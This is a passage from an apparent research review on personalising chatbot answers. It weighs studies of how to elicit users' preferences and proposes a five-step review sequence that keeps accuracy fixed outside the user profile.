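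People who asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, put less weight on length in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers put more. Their relative priorities among broad attributes did not predict this weight. Broad questions also tend to get similar answers from everyone. Average importance ratings for helpfulness and factuality were about 89 out of 100. "Would you like this shorter?" is therefore probably a better question than "How important is conciseness to you?"

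Chen and colleagues found that the most useful personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model shared by all users improved them by 1.11 points. Asking may still be worthwhile for rare needs, because they hardly affect the average.

People can also agree with a plausible description without checking whether it is true. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people explained choices they had not made. In the weights-to-words experiments, the screen's suggestions came from what people had just chosen, so someone who affirmed every suggestion would add no information, but the system would still treat the answers as further evidence. Asking people to choose a level without suggesting one first would reduce this risk, though it would take more effort.

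Effort matters because people get tired or lose interest. Twenty choices with three inferences each means 60 extra judgments, and the participants were paid to make them. None of these experiments measured how quickly the quality of people's answers declines, and the simulated users in the AMPLe, PrefDisco and CAPE tests could not get tired.

### A sequence for user review

These findings suggest a short review that a designer could build into a chatbot. So far, studies have tested parts of this review, but not the whole sequence.

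1. **Fix shared protections outside the profile.** Accuracy keeps its shared weight of 2 whatever the user says about brevity or warmth, and the designer checks accuracy separately after personalisation. The loss of accuracy in PrefDisco shows why that check is needed. Shared weights have improved predictions on real choices, but these studies did not test whether they protect accuracy when a chatbot writes new answers.

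2. **Show the user which dimensions the system kept and which it dropped.** The list should distinguish "you seem indifferent to this" from "we have too little evidence". Wojtowicz and colleagues tested summaries of people's strongest likes and dislikes, and people preferred the edited versions. They did not test showing people the dimensions that the selector had dropped.

3. **Ask where the evidence is thin and the answer could matter.** The uncertainty should come from the fitted model, not from a language model's stated confidence. When the researchers behind *Agentic-Priors* (2026) asked a language model for plausible ranges for users' weights, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold. Choosing questions by uncertainty has worked with simulated users, and the weights-to-words edits helped real people most when there were few choices to learn from. Nobody in these studies tested giving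 extra priority to rare but serious needs, such as screen-reader access.

4. **Let the user add a dimension.** A box for anything the list has missed costs the other 99 users almost nothing. The system then has to score answers on the new dimension and show the user a high-scoring and a low-scoring example, to check that it has understood. The written feedback that Chen and colleagues analysed suggests that people can volunteer useful requests, but AMPLe, CAPE and weights to words all used fixed lists, so this step is untested.

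5. **Re-test dropped dimensions periodically.** For layout, the chatbot could occasionally offer two versions of the same answer. For accuracy, paid raters could compare answers that differ by a typical 1 unit instead of 0.2. Twenty such comparisons would provide about as much information about the weight as 500 ordinary ones, if the differences in reward are small. The raters' weights can only inform the shared weight, however, and how often to repeat these tests is an open question. None of these studies tried them.
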